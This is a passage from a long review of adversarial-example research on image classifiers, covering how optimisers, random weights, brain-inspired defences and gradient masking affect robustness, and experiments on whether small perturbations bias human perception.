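| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Imagenette | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

The attacks came from Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, so they were probably strong. But the researchers chose the budgets separately for each data set, and the networks scored between about 30% and 70% under L-infinity attack. Normally trained networks would score far lower at 8/255, so the budgets must have been small. The averages also include random noise, which is much less harmful than an attack.

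Ma and colleagues trace the difference to parts of the signal that a network doesn't need. They removed faint or high-frequency components from the training images, and accuracy on the original test images stayed high. Training therefore does little to constrain how the network responds to those components, so the response depends on the optimiser.

A linear model with two inputs shows how the optimiser can affect vulnerability. Suppose every training input is a multiple of (10, 1) and the correct output is that multiple. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along (10, 1) and reaches about (0.099, 0.0099). A simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient moves both weights equally and reaches about (0.091, 0.091). Both models fit the data perfectly, but their weight vectors have L2 lengths of 0.0995 and 0.1286, so the second is 29% more sensitive to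 the worst small change in the input.

Ma and colleagues compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of deep networks and found that networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven data sets. The bound can't fully explain the difference in robustness, since on CIFAR-100 it was only about 4% higher for Adam than for SGD, while robust accuracy was 10 points lower. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which the SGD solution is provably more robust in both norms. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Adam did worse than several versions of SGD under adversarial training when the step size fell in stages.

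The choice of optimiser thus affects robustness even when the batches stay the same. SGD produces less fragile networks than Adam does, but Vardi, Frei and their colleagues proved that even an idealised full-batch version of SGD can produce fragile ones.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network can be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for nearly every input $x$ with $d$ values, an L2 change of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. An attacker can find this change by following the gradient.

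Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the need for narrowing layers in the two-layer case, covering most widths that aren't exponentially large. They also showed that one step is enough. This is a step on the input, as in FGSM, not a training step on the weights. Their network has $k$ neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the input, using a random weight vector $w_j$ of length about 1, and applies ψ, which is the ReLU or a smooth function. The score adds up the results with random signs and divides by $\sqrt k$:

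$$N(x)=\frac{\pm\,\psi(w_1\cdot x)\pm\dots\pm\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt k}$$

The input has length $\sqrt d$.

With ReLU neurons, the score is typically about 0.7 in size, because the random signs make most contributions cancel. The gradient with respect to the input also has a length of about 0.7, and it barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$, so the network is almost linear around the input. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the score, is therefore usually enough to bring the score to zero, and moving slightly further reverses its sign. For an input with 150,528 values, the input's length, $\sqrt d$, is 388, so the change is about 0.26% of that length.

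In experiments on networks with more than about 50 inputs and 50 neurons, a single step reversed the answer in every case. This also worked in networks with up to six hidden layers, if they were wide enough. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the theory to other kinds of neuron.

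A random network has no correct answers, so reversing its output isn't an error in the usual sense. But the theorems show that networks of this kind are normally sensitive, so a trained network can be vulnerable simply because training didn't remove the sensitivity it started with. In a small test on trained networks, Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST digits to length 28 and taught networks to tell odd digits from even ones. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, they found an adversarial example a few units away.

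The same reasoning applies to a brain only if its connections resemble independent random weights, but even a newborn's brain has a good deal of structure.

### Learners without gradient descent

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible margin. Its training problem has a single best set of weights, so a method that uses all the data at once and a method that takes one example at a time will arrive at the same weights if both run to completion. The SVM's vulnerability therefore can't depend on which method is used.

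It can still be vulnerable. If the score is $w\cdot x+b$, the smallest changes that reach the boundary are

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}\;\text{ in L2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_j|w_j|}\;\text{ in L-infinity}$$

If all 150,528 weights are the same size, the L∞ distance to the boundary is 388 times smaller than the L2 distance. An image at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary can then cross it if every pixel value changes by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

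Nearest neighbour doesn't fit any weights. Suppose the closest stored image $a$ has one label and another stored image $b$ has a different one. The L2 change needed to make $b$ as close as $a$ is

$$\frac{\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2}{2\|a-b\|}$$

If $x$ lies 10 units from $a$ and 10.1 from $b$, and they are 12 units apart, a change of 0.084 is enough to make $b$ the nearer of the two. For the well-separated clusters in the theorems, the same formula gives a large distance. Goodfellow's report that nearest neighbour is vulnerable on real images suggests that near-ties like the first example are common there.

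A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5, and standard training chooses these tests by trying possible splits, without gradients. The tree's output changes in steps, and a tiny change to a tested pixel just above a threshold can send the image down another branch. How often this happens depends on how close the thresholds are to ordinary pixel values.

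Some alternatives are less fragile than others. Yao and colleagues cite Goodfellow's early finding that radial basis function models, which respond only to inputs close to certain stored patterns, resist FGSM much better than standard networks but are much less accurate. Still, the SVM's vulnerability alone shows that batch training isn't necessary.

Batch training also doesn't guarantee the usual degree of vulnerability, because engineers train robust networks in batches too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used batches of 1,024 images for training sets of up to 10 million and 2,048 for larger ones, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* mentions a robust ImageNet network trained with batches of 4,096. In Zimmer and Karame's tests, a single adversarially trained network scored 69% against transfer attacks and 68% against query attacks.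 They also searched 100 combinations of ordinary training settings, and the best they found scored 51% and 30%.

### The comparison that would isolate the batch

To find out whether batches matter in themselves, an experimenter would have to vary two things that the phrase "online learning" combines. One is how many examples contribute to each update, and the other is the order in which they arrive. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives four schedules:

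| Examples per update | Order | Step size | Updates per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | shuffled | η | about 195 |
| 256 | similar images together | η | about 195 |
| 1 | shuffled | η/256 | 50,000 |
| 1 | similar images together | η/256 | 50,000 |

All four networks would start from the same weights and see the same images equally often. They couldn't use batch normalisation, because with one example per batch the mean equals the example's own value, so a fully connected layer would output only the learned offset β, whatever the image. They couldn't use momentum either, because it adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update. At the usual setting of 0.9, that sum acts much like an average over the last ten or so examples, so training on single examples would resemble training on small batches.

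The experimenter would also have to compare the networks at equal accuracy on unaltered images. The two networks that Zimmer and Karame trained with different step sizes had accuracies of 83% and 95%, so their difference in robustness may partly reflect how well each had learned the task. Training on similar images together could cause an even larger gap in accuracy, because a network often forgets earlier classes while it learns later ones. The experimenter should use both AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the networks, at several budgets. At 8/255 alone, all four networks might score close to zero, which would hide a real difference.

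If the step-size approximation holds, the first and third networks should be about equally vulnerable. A difference between the shuffled and ordered versions would suggest that the order in which the examples arrive affects vulnerability, rather than the averaging.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison in full. Kamath and colleagues, and Galloway and colleagues with their MNIST networks, came close on the first factor by holding the ratio of step size to batch size constant. Yao and colleagues stopped at batches of 16, and Zimmer and Karame at 32. All these experiments varied batch size, but none varied the order of the examples, which is where an animal's experience differs most from a network's training set.

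## Do brain-like circuits and learning rules make networks robust?

If something in biology protects brains from adversarial examples, copying it should protect a network. Researchers have copied several candidates, from the electrical behaviour of single neurons to the layout of the eye. Most of the copies looked robust in their first tests, but several lost most of that robustness under more careful attacks.

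### Neurons that act like switches

FGSM works by adding up tiny changes across a great many inputs. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) pointed out that a biological neuron is poorly suited to such sums. It receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, whose membranes contain channels that respond almost like switches. As a result, only about ten to a hundred inputs add up linearly, and a small change in each is rarely enough to switch a channel.

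Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the loss rather than modeling dendrites directly. The penalty pushed every neuron into saturation, the flat part of its response curve, where a small change in input hardly affects the output. For a neuron with the sigmoid response $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, the penalty is proportional to the slope of the curve, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. They tested the networks on MNIST, using FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale.

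| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| ReLU | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks did better than adversarially trained ones without seeing any adversarial examples in training. They also resisted attacks that took many steps, and in some cases 30 million steps didn't change a network's answer.

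Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge's *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) offered a simpler explanation. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients FGSM used. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a normal network. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero. With no gradient signs to use, FGSM left those images unchanged, so the network was just being tested on clean digits.

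The zeros come from rounding. If a sigmoid neuron receives an input of 40, its output differs from 1 by about $4\times10^{-18}$. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent a number that close to 1, so the computer stores the output as 1 and calculates a slope of $1\times(1-1)=0$. Dividing the input by ten leaves the neuron clearly "on", with an output of 0.982, but gives it a usable slope of about 0.018.

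Brendel and Bethge exploited this by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, then showing the resulting images to the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. A similar correction for a saturated ReLU network cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They couldn't be sure the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, because they didn't have the original code. But the many-step attacks in the original paper also followed gradients, so the failure of those attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

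This is a clear case of gradient masking, in which errors lie close to an image but the gradient there doesn't help an attacker find them. The gradient may be zero, as here, or it may change so erratically from point to point that following it doesn't lead to an error. Randomness inside the network can have the same effect, because each calculation gives a different direction. Simple checks can expose the problem. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as one that uses no gradients.

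One of Nayebi and Ganguli's arguments doesn't depend on saturation. Their networks developed a few very strong weights and many near zero, as brains do, and this can help even a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier compares an image with two templates, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that are at right angles and have length 1. If the image equals $w_1$, the smallest L-infinity change that reverses the answer is

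$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\sum_j |w_{2j}-w_{1j}|}$$

Concentrating the weights in a few pixels makes the denominator smaller, so the attacker needs a larger change per pixel. In simulations, heavy-tailed random weights raised the required change, relative to the average strength of the image, by almost 40%, and weights drawn from a saturated network raised it by up to 300%. But the benefit is specific to the L-infinity norm. The L2 change needed in this example is $1/\sqrt2$ regardless of how the weights are distributed.

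### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, started from models of memory instead of single neurons. An associative memory stores patterns and responds to an input according to how well it matches each of them. Their version classified MNIST digits using 2,000 learned patterns. Each pattern's influence depends on its overlap $x$ with the image, raised to a power $n$:

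$$F_n(x)=\begin{cases}x^n & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

The power $n$ determines whether many weak matches can outweigh a strong one. Suppose one pattern supports "3" with an overlap of 0.9, and 100 patterns support "8" with an overlap of 0.5 each. With $n=2$, the totals are 0.81 for "3" and 25 for "8", so the answer is "8". With $n=30$, they are about 0.04 and 0.0000001, so the answer is "3". As $n$ rose, the learned patterns changed from fragments shared by several digits into something like whole digits. Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU similarly uses a power to stop a network from averaging over clusters.

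Krotov and Hopfield changed each test digit step by step towards the model's second choice until the label changed. For $n=2$ and $n=3$, the result looked like the original digit with some speckle. For $n=30$, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint trace of the other digit. A person might also hesitate over such an image. The $n=30$ model correctly classified 97% of the images made to fool the low-power models, and it was almost as accurate as they were on unaltered digits.

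The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because each of those images was only one step past the decision boundary of the model it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues found that such minimal perturbations often transfer badly until they are enlarged. A fairer test would enlarge the perturbations and compare all the models under white-box attack at fixed perturbation budgets. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) cautions that robustness in a dense associative memory doesn't imply that other networks with high-power activations are robust.

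Krotov and Hopfield trained all their models by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients layer by layer, so any gain in robustness came from how the units respond to their inputs rather than from a new learning rule.

### Learning without exact backpropagation

Backpropagation updates a hidden layer by sending the output error $e$ backwards through the same weights $W$ that carried the signal forwards. The hidden neurons receive $W^{\mathsf T}e$, which is then scaled by the slope of each neuron's activation function. To do the same, a brain would need return connections that exactly match its forward ones. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) calls this requirement biologically implausible and reviews some alternatives.

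Feedback alignment replaces $W^{\mathsf T}$ with a fixed random matrix $B$, so the hidden neurons receive $Be$ instead. Hebbian learning doesn't use the error and strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and its connections change according to the local prediction error. Under some conditions, these updates closely resemble those of backpropagation, so it isn't obvious that they would make a network more robust.

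None of these rules prevents a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows the forward weights can backpropagate through them to the pixels however the network was trained. But an experimenter who attacked a feedback-alignment network using the gradients from its own training would be using the feedback weights $B$ instead of the transposed forward weights $W^{\mathsf T}$. The attack would then go in the wrong direction, making the network look more robust than it is.

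*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* cites an earlier benchmark that found networks trained with bio-inspired rules less accurate than those trained with backpropagation, but "intrinsically" robust to attacks, whether or not the attacker had access to the network. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a new rule that allows no negative weights. Under PGD attacks, networks trained with this rule kept a stable accuracy up to a perturbation magnitude of 0.1, after which it declined steadily, while networks trained with backpropagation did worse.

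There are reasons for caution about both results. FGSM and PGD need useful gradients, so a flat accuracy curve could reflect either real robustness or masked gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to tell them apart. Networks trained with these rules are also less accurate, and they may be harder to fool because they learned less and missed the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. A local rule doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the running sum of examples is a simple Hebbian-style rule and is fragile on clustered data.

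### A model of visual cortex in front of a network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well 30 ImageNet networks could predict the recorded responses of 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The networks that predicted these responses better were also more accurate under weak PGD attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

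They then built a model of V1 and used it to replace the first block of a standard network. The model processes an image in three stages:

- A bank of fixed filters responds to stripes of particular widths and orientations, in proportions taken from recordings of monkey neurons.
- Half the units imitate "simple" cells, which respond only if light and dark fall in the right places. The other half imitate "complex" cells, which respond to the stripes wherever the light and dark parts fall.
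- Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its average activity, as real neurons roughly do.

The rest of the network then learned to classify ImageNet images in the usual way. Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole system with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise. Larger perturbations eventually reduced its accuracy to zero, and more steps made the attack stronger, as expected if the gradients are informative.

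| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Unaltered images | PGD, small budgets | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With V1 model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The V1 model nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks made only tiny changes to the images. The L-infinity limits on the change to any pixel value ranged from 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness step, to 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

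Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the V1 model by putting it in front of a small CIFAR-10 network and attacking the network with 20-step PGD at a standard L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255. They also tried replacing the V1 model with a wavelet transform, a fixed mathematical filter that analyses an image at several scales and uses no biological data.

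| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

At this budget, the V1 model did no better than guessing among ten classes, although an ordinary network scored zero. An adversarially trained network was over three times as accurate as the V1 model under attack, and about as accurate on unaltered images. The two studies used different data and networks, so they don't contradict each other directly. Together they suggest that the V1 model slightly increases the change to an image needed to cause an error, but not enough to matter at the budgets researchers normally use.

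Noise accounts for most of the benefit. When Dapello and colleagues removed it from their V1 model, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points. Removing the complex cells lowered it by 4.5 points, and replacing the monkeys' mix of filters with an even mix made no clear difference. More than half of the gain remained when they trained with noise but switched it off for the attack, so besides confusing the attacker, noise during training makes the later layers rely on steadier patterns. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 helped less than half as much as the full V1 model, so the filters and the noise work better together.

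Noise also makes robustness hard to measure. In Su and Kempe's tests, the noisy V1 model scored 27.6% under AutoAttack but 9.5% under PGD, even though AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. The noise probably disrupted AutoAttack, and an attack better adapted to noise might push the noisy networks' scores below their PGD figures.

### Networks trained to match recorded activity

Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and uses brain recordings during training. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording from about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. They calculated how similar the patterns of neural activity were for each pair of photographs. Single recordings were too noisy for this, so they trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses and compared its less noisy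 predictions instead.

They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 in greyscale and, at the same time, to find the same pairs of photographs similar as the mice did:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{network}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\Big)^2$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the responses to photographs $i$ and $j$, from −1 to 1, and α sets how much the match counts. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Under the heaviest random noise, the mouse-matched network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for a normal one. Matching a shuffled version of the similarities, or those of another trained network, helped less. Li and colleagues also reported greater robustness to adversarial attacks.

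The mouse data wasn't essential. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the mouse similarities correlated strongly (0.83) with simple similarities between the photographs' pixels. They replaced the mouse data with a rule based on pixels alone. Under this rule, the network should give matching responses to pairs of photographs whose pixel similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.8, opposite responses to pairs below −0.8, and unrelated responses to all other pairs.

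Networks trained this way were about as robust as the mouse-matched ones to random noise, to FGSM perturbations transferred from a normal network, and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large perturbation and shrinks it using only the network's predicted labels. Neither kind of network resisted SimBA, another gradient-free attack, which changes one pixel or frequency at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. The pixel rule mainly protected against fine-grained, high-frequency changes. Attias and colleagues didn't use white-box attacks in these comparisons, so the networks may well be less robust than these results suggest.

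In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. They reported that matching networks to IT made them more robust and brought their behaviour closer to that of people. The pixel result may not apply to IT, because responses there depend much less directly on individual pixels than in V1. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024) trained networks jointly on object recognition and human EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Robustness improved consistently, but only to a limited extent.

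### Eye-like sampling and many scales

The eye samples a scene unevenly, seeing fine detail only near the point it is looking at. *Biologically inspired mechanisms for adversarial robustness* (2020) gave networks this uneven sampling, which it calls "retinal fixations". It also tested "cortical fixations", which combine views of the scene at several scales. Each mechanism improved accuracy under several versions of PGD by between 0 and about 30%, but only for small perturbations, with ε around 0.02. Retinal fixations caused almost no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

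Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made a much stronger claim for input at many scales. Their defence shrinks an image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies and gives the whole stack to one network. A rule called CrossMax then combines predictions from several of the network's layers and stops any single layer or class from dominating. They reported that, without adversarial training, the defence achieved 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

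Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and found severe gradient masking. The noise made the loss jump up and down so sharply that following its gradient was nearly useless, and CrossMax hid the gradient further. They also tried the original attack on a version of the network altered so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. It found one only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack in stages, keeping the L-infinity budget at 8/255:

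| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on a copy that averages its layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Combining this attack with another brought accuracy down to 10.9%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Adversarial training reaches about 74% on CIFAR-10 under the same limit on perturbation size. Fort found a bug in an early version of the reply that allowed perturbations ten times too large, and these are the corrected figures.

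The cat-like gradients are poor evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can have such gradients and still be easy to fool.

### From protected models to brains

These results show that a brain-like component can make a network more robust, but any robustness brains have may come from something else. In two of these cases, a substitute that used no biological data worked at least as well. Wavelets with plain noise outperformed the model of monkey V1, and pixel similarities worked as well as the recordings from mice.

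A close match to recorded neurons isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. Dapello and colleagues found that their V1 model predicted the responses of monkey neurons about equally well with and without noise, even though removing the noise made the network far easier to fool. They also found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any normally trained network. As Nayebi and Ganguli point out, it is unclear whether brains train against their own adversarial examples, so the similarity may have another cause. For example, learning to ignore faint, fine-grained patterns might make networks both more robust and more like V1.

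The amount of noise in the model also depends on the time window chosen. Dapello and colleagues matched the noise to a 25-millisecond window, in which a V1 neuron fires an average of 0.324 times in response to an image. With a variance equal to the mean, the standard deviation is about 1.8 times the mean. If the next stage of the brain instead added up spikes over 250 milliseconds at the same rate, the standard deviation would be only 0.56 times the mean. Noise might therefore protect quick judgements more than slower ones.

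The failures don't show that brains are fragile, because every model leaves out most of the biology it imitates. A saturation penalty imitates only one property of dendrites, and a stack of blurred images lacks the eye movements that let a person look again at whatever seemed odd. Apart from the work on local learning rules, these experiments trained their networks by backpropagation, so they test ideas about the brain's circuitry much more than ideas about how it learns. To show that a mechanism protects a living brain, an experimenter would have to weaken that mechanism in an animal and find that smaller perturbations then cause errors.

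## Do small perturbations change what people report seeing?

Researchers can't run PGD on a living brain, so behavioural experiments on people use transfer attacks. Goodfellow argued that if brains made the same mistakes as networks, adversarial images would be optical illusions for people. He later joined a team that looked for such illusions.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph to interrupt further processing of it. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog. In other sessions they chose between a spider and a snake, or between broccoli and cabbage.

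The display was short for two reasons. People with plenty of time rarely confuse cats with dogs, so a small effect would not show up. A short display also gives the feedback connections in the visual cortex little time to act, so the brain works more like the networks in the study, which have no feedback.

The team computed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They put a model of the retina in front of each network to blur the image towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the perturbations couldn't depend on detail people can't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 (the L-infinity limit), which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough for people to notice on the screen.

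A disturbance that large might cause errors whatever its pattern, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also did worse with the upright perturbations, with lower accuracy in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results on one pair of classes. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include the data from these 38 people as their Experiment 1, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval).

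The flipped control can't rule out that the upright perturbations hid important details, such as the outline of an ear. In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and participants still had to answer "cat" or "dog". The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance. Hidden details can't explain this result, because hiding part of an aeroplane would give nobody a reason to prefer "dog". The bias was clear in people's fastest answers but undetectable in their slowest.

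Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of the original rise in errors could still come from the perturbations obscuring parts of the image. When they gave another 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control ones. This 4.6-point difference is similar in size to the original effect, so obscured detail could explain a large share of it, although these participants worked online rather than in a laboratory.

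Viewing time mattered a great deal for some pictures. In a later talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) described a perturbed picture of a spider that about 70% of people took for a snake when it was shown briefly. He told the audience, who could look at it for longer, that everyone would call it a spider.

Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people give the unaltered photograph. They assumed that the perturbation was too small to change the correct label, as judged by someone with no time limit. A hurried person can be wrong by this standard, but an unhurried person hardly can, because unhurried judgement sets the standard. The team accepted that any attempt to fool people with unlimited time would need a better way to establish the correct label.

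They offered two explanations for why the effect fades with time. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust once it has had time to act. Or people may remain vulnerable to other perturbations that an attacker can't find using networks without feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only perturbations made on networks without feedback.

### Comparing two versions of a picture

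The experiments with flashed images left open whether perturbations of the size that fools networks affect people who can look as long as they like. Elsayed said in his talk that asking people to name a single picture was not a sensitive enough test, so the team began asking them to compare two pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues used this method in their Experiments 2 to 4, with about 390 people in each.

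Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on screen until the participant answered. Both versions showed the same object and differed only in their perturbations, so the object couldn't favour either answer. The L-infinity budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants worked online, on different screens and at different distances, so the researchers computed perturbations that still fooled the six networks when the image was rotated, shrunk or shifted.

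| Experiment | The two versions, if the question is about cats | Choices beyond the 50% expected from guessing (95% interval) | What else could explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 3 to 5 points | One perturbation may sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | The unflipped perturbation may distort the picture more visibly |
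| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

Each experiment addresses a weakness in another. Sharpening can't easily explain the result of Experiment 3, because both versions carry the same perturbation, flipped in one of them. The problem with Experiment 3 is that the unflipped perturbations look more distorting, but the researchers found in a separate check that people weren't choosing on that basis. In Experiment 4, the researchers asked people for the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. People's answers to the same pair changed with the question, so they can't have been picking whichever version looked sharper, stranger or more attractive.

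The intervals in the table average over all four budgets. The bias grew with the budget, but it was already reliable at 2/255 in all three experiments. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at that budget. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

A two-point effect is too small to detect in any one person. Each participant made 96 choices that counted, or about 24 at each budget if the trials were evenly divided. Someone guessing on 24 trials will often score 10 points above or below 50%. Averaging over 389 people reduces the typical error to about half a point, which is why the study could detect the bias. The study shows that people lean towards the network's answer on average, but not how many of them do.

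The bias appeared for every class tested, and the researchers found no sign that a handful of images accounted for it or that more conspicuous perturbations worked better. But across individual images, people's bias correlated only weakly with that of a network not used in the attack. The correlation was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4.

People in Experiment 4 may have been responding to something as broad as "animal" rather than anything specific to cats, because every pair set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep against chair, dog against bottle, cat against truck, and elephant against clock. In early results that Elsayed presented, pictures perturbed towards "cat" and "dog" had only a small and unreliable effect, which he suggested was because the two animals share too many features.

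The instructions also told participants that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, and asked them to use their own judgement. Some may still have tried to guess the machine's answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can do this surprisingly well. This is a bigger concern for the larger perturbations, because at 2/255 there is little visible to base a guess on.

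### A bias and a mistake

In Experiments 3 and 4 neither answer was right or wrong, so participants couldn't make a mistake. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two bird pictures hasn't mistaken a bird for a cat, because she can make that choice while quite certain that both are birds.

Veerabadran and colleagues largely agree. They write that the change in perception is "not nearly as dramatic" as in networks, and they report that people made relatively few errors when naming single perturbed images, even at 16/255. They claim only that the faint perturbations also bias people slightly toward the network's answer. The low error rate helps their case, since it suggests that the perturbations hadn't turned the pictures into real examples of the other class.

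A standard model of such choices gives a rough idea of how far a bias is from a mistake. Suppose each picture produces an impression of "cat-likeness" that varies randomly from one viewing to the next, following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the perturbations make one version more cat-like by an amount $d$ on average, people choose it with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

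where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A rate of 52% then means that $d$ is about 0.07, and a rate of 56% means that it is about 0.21.

Now suppose the same person names a single bird picture and wrongly says "cat" once in a hundred viewings. Her average impression must then lie 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, on the bird side. A shift of 0.07 toward "cat" raises her error rate from 1% to 1.2%, and a shift of 0.21 raises it to 1.7%. To make her wrong half the time, the shift would have to be 2.33, about 11 times the larger of these. A real effect on perception can therefore leave almost every answer unchanged, though this calculation assumes that impressions are equally noisy in both tasks, which may not be true.

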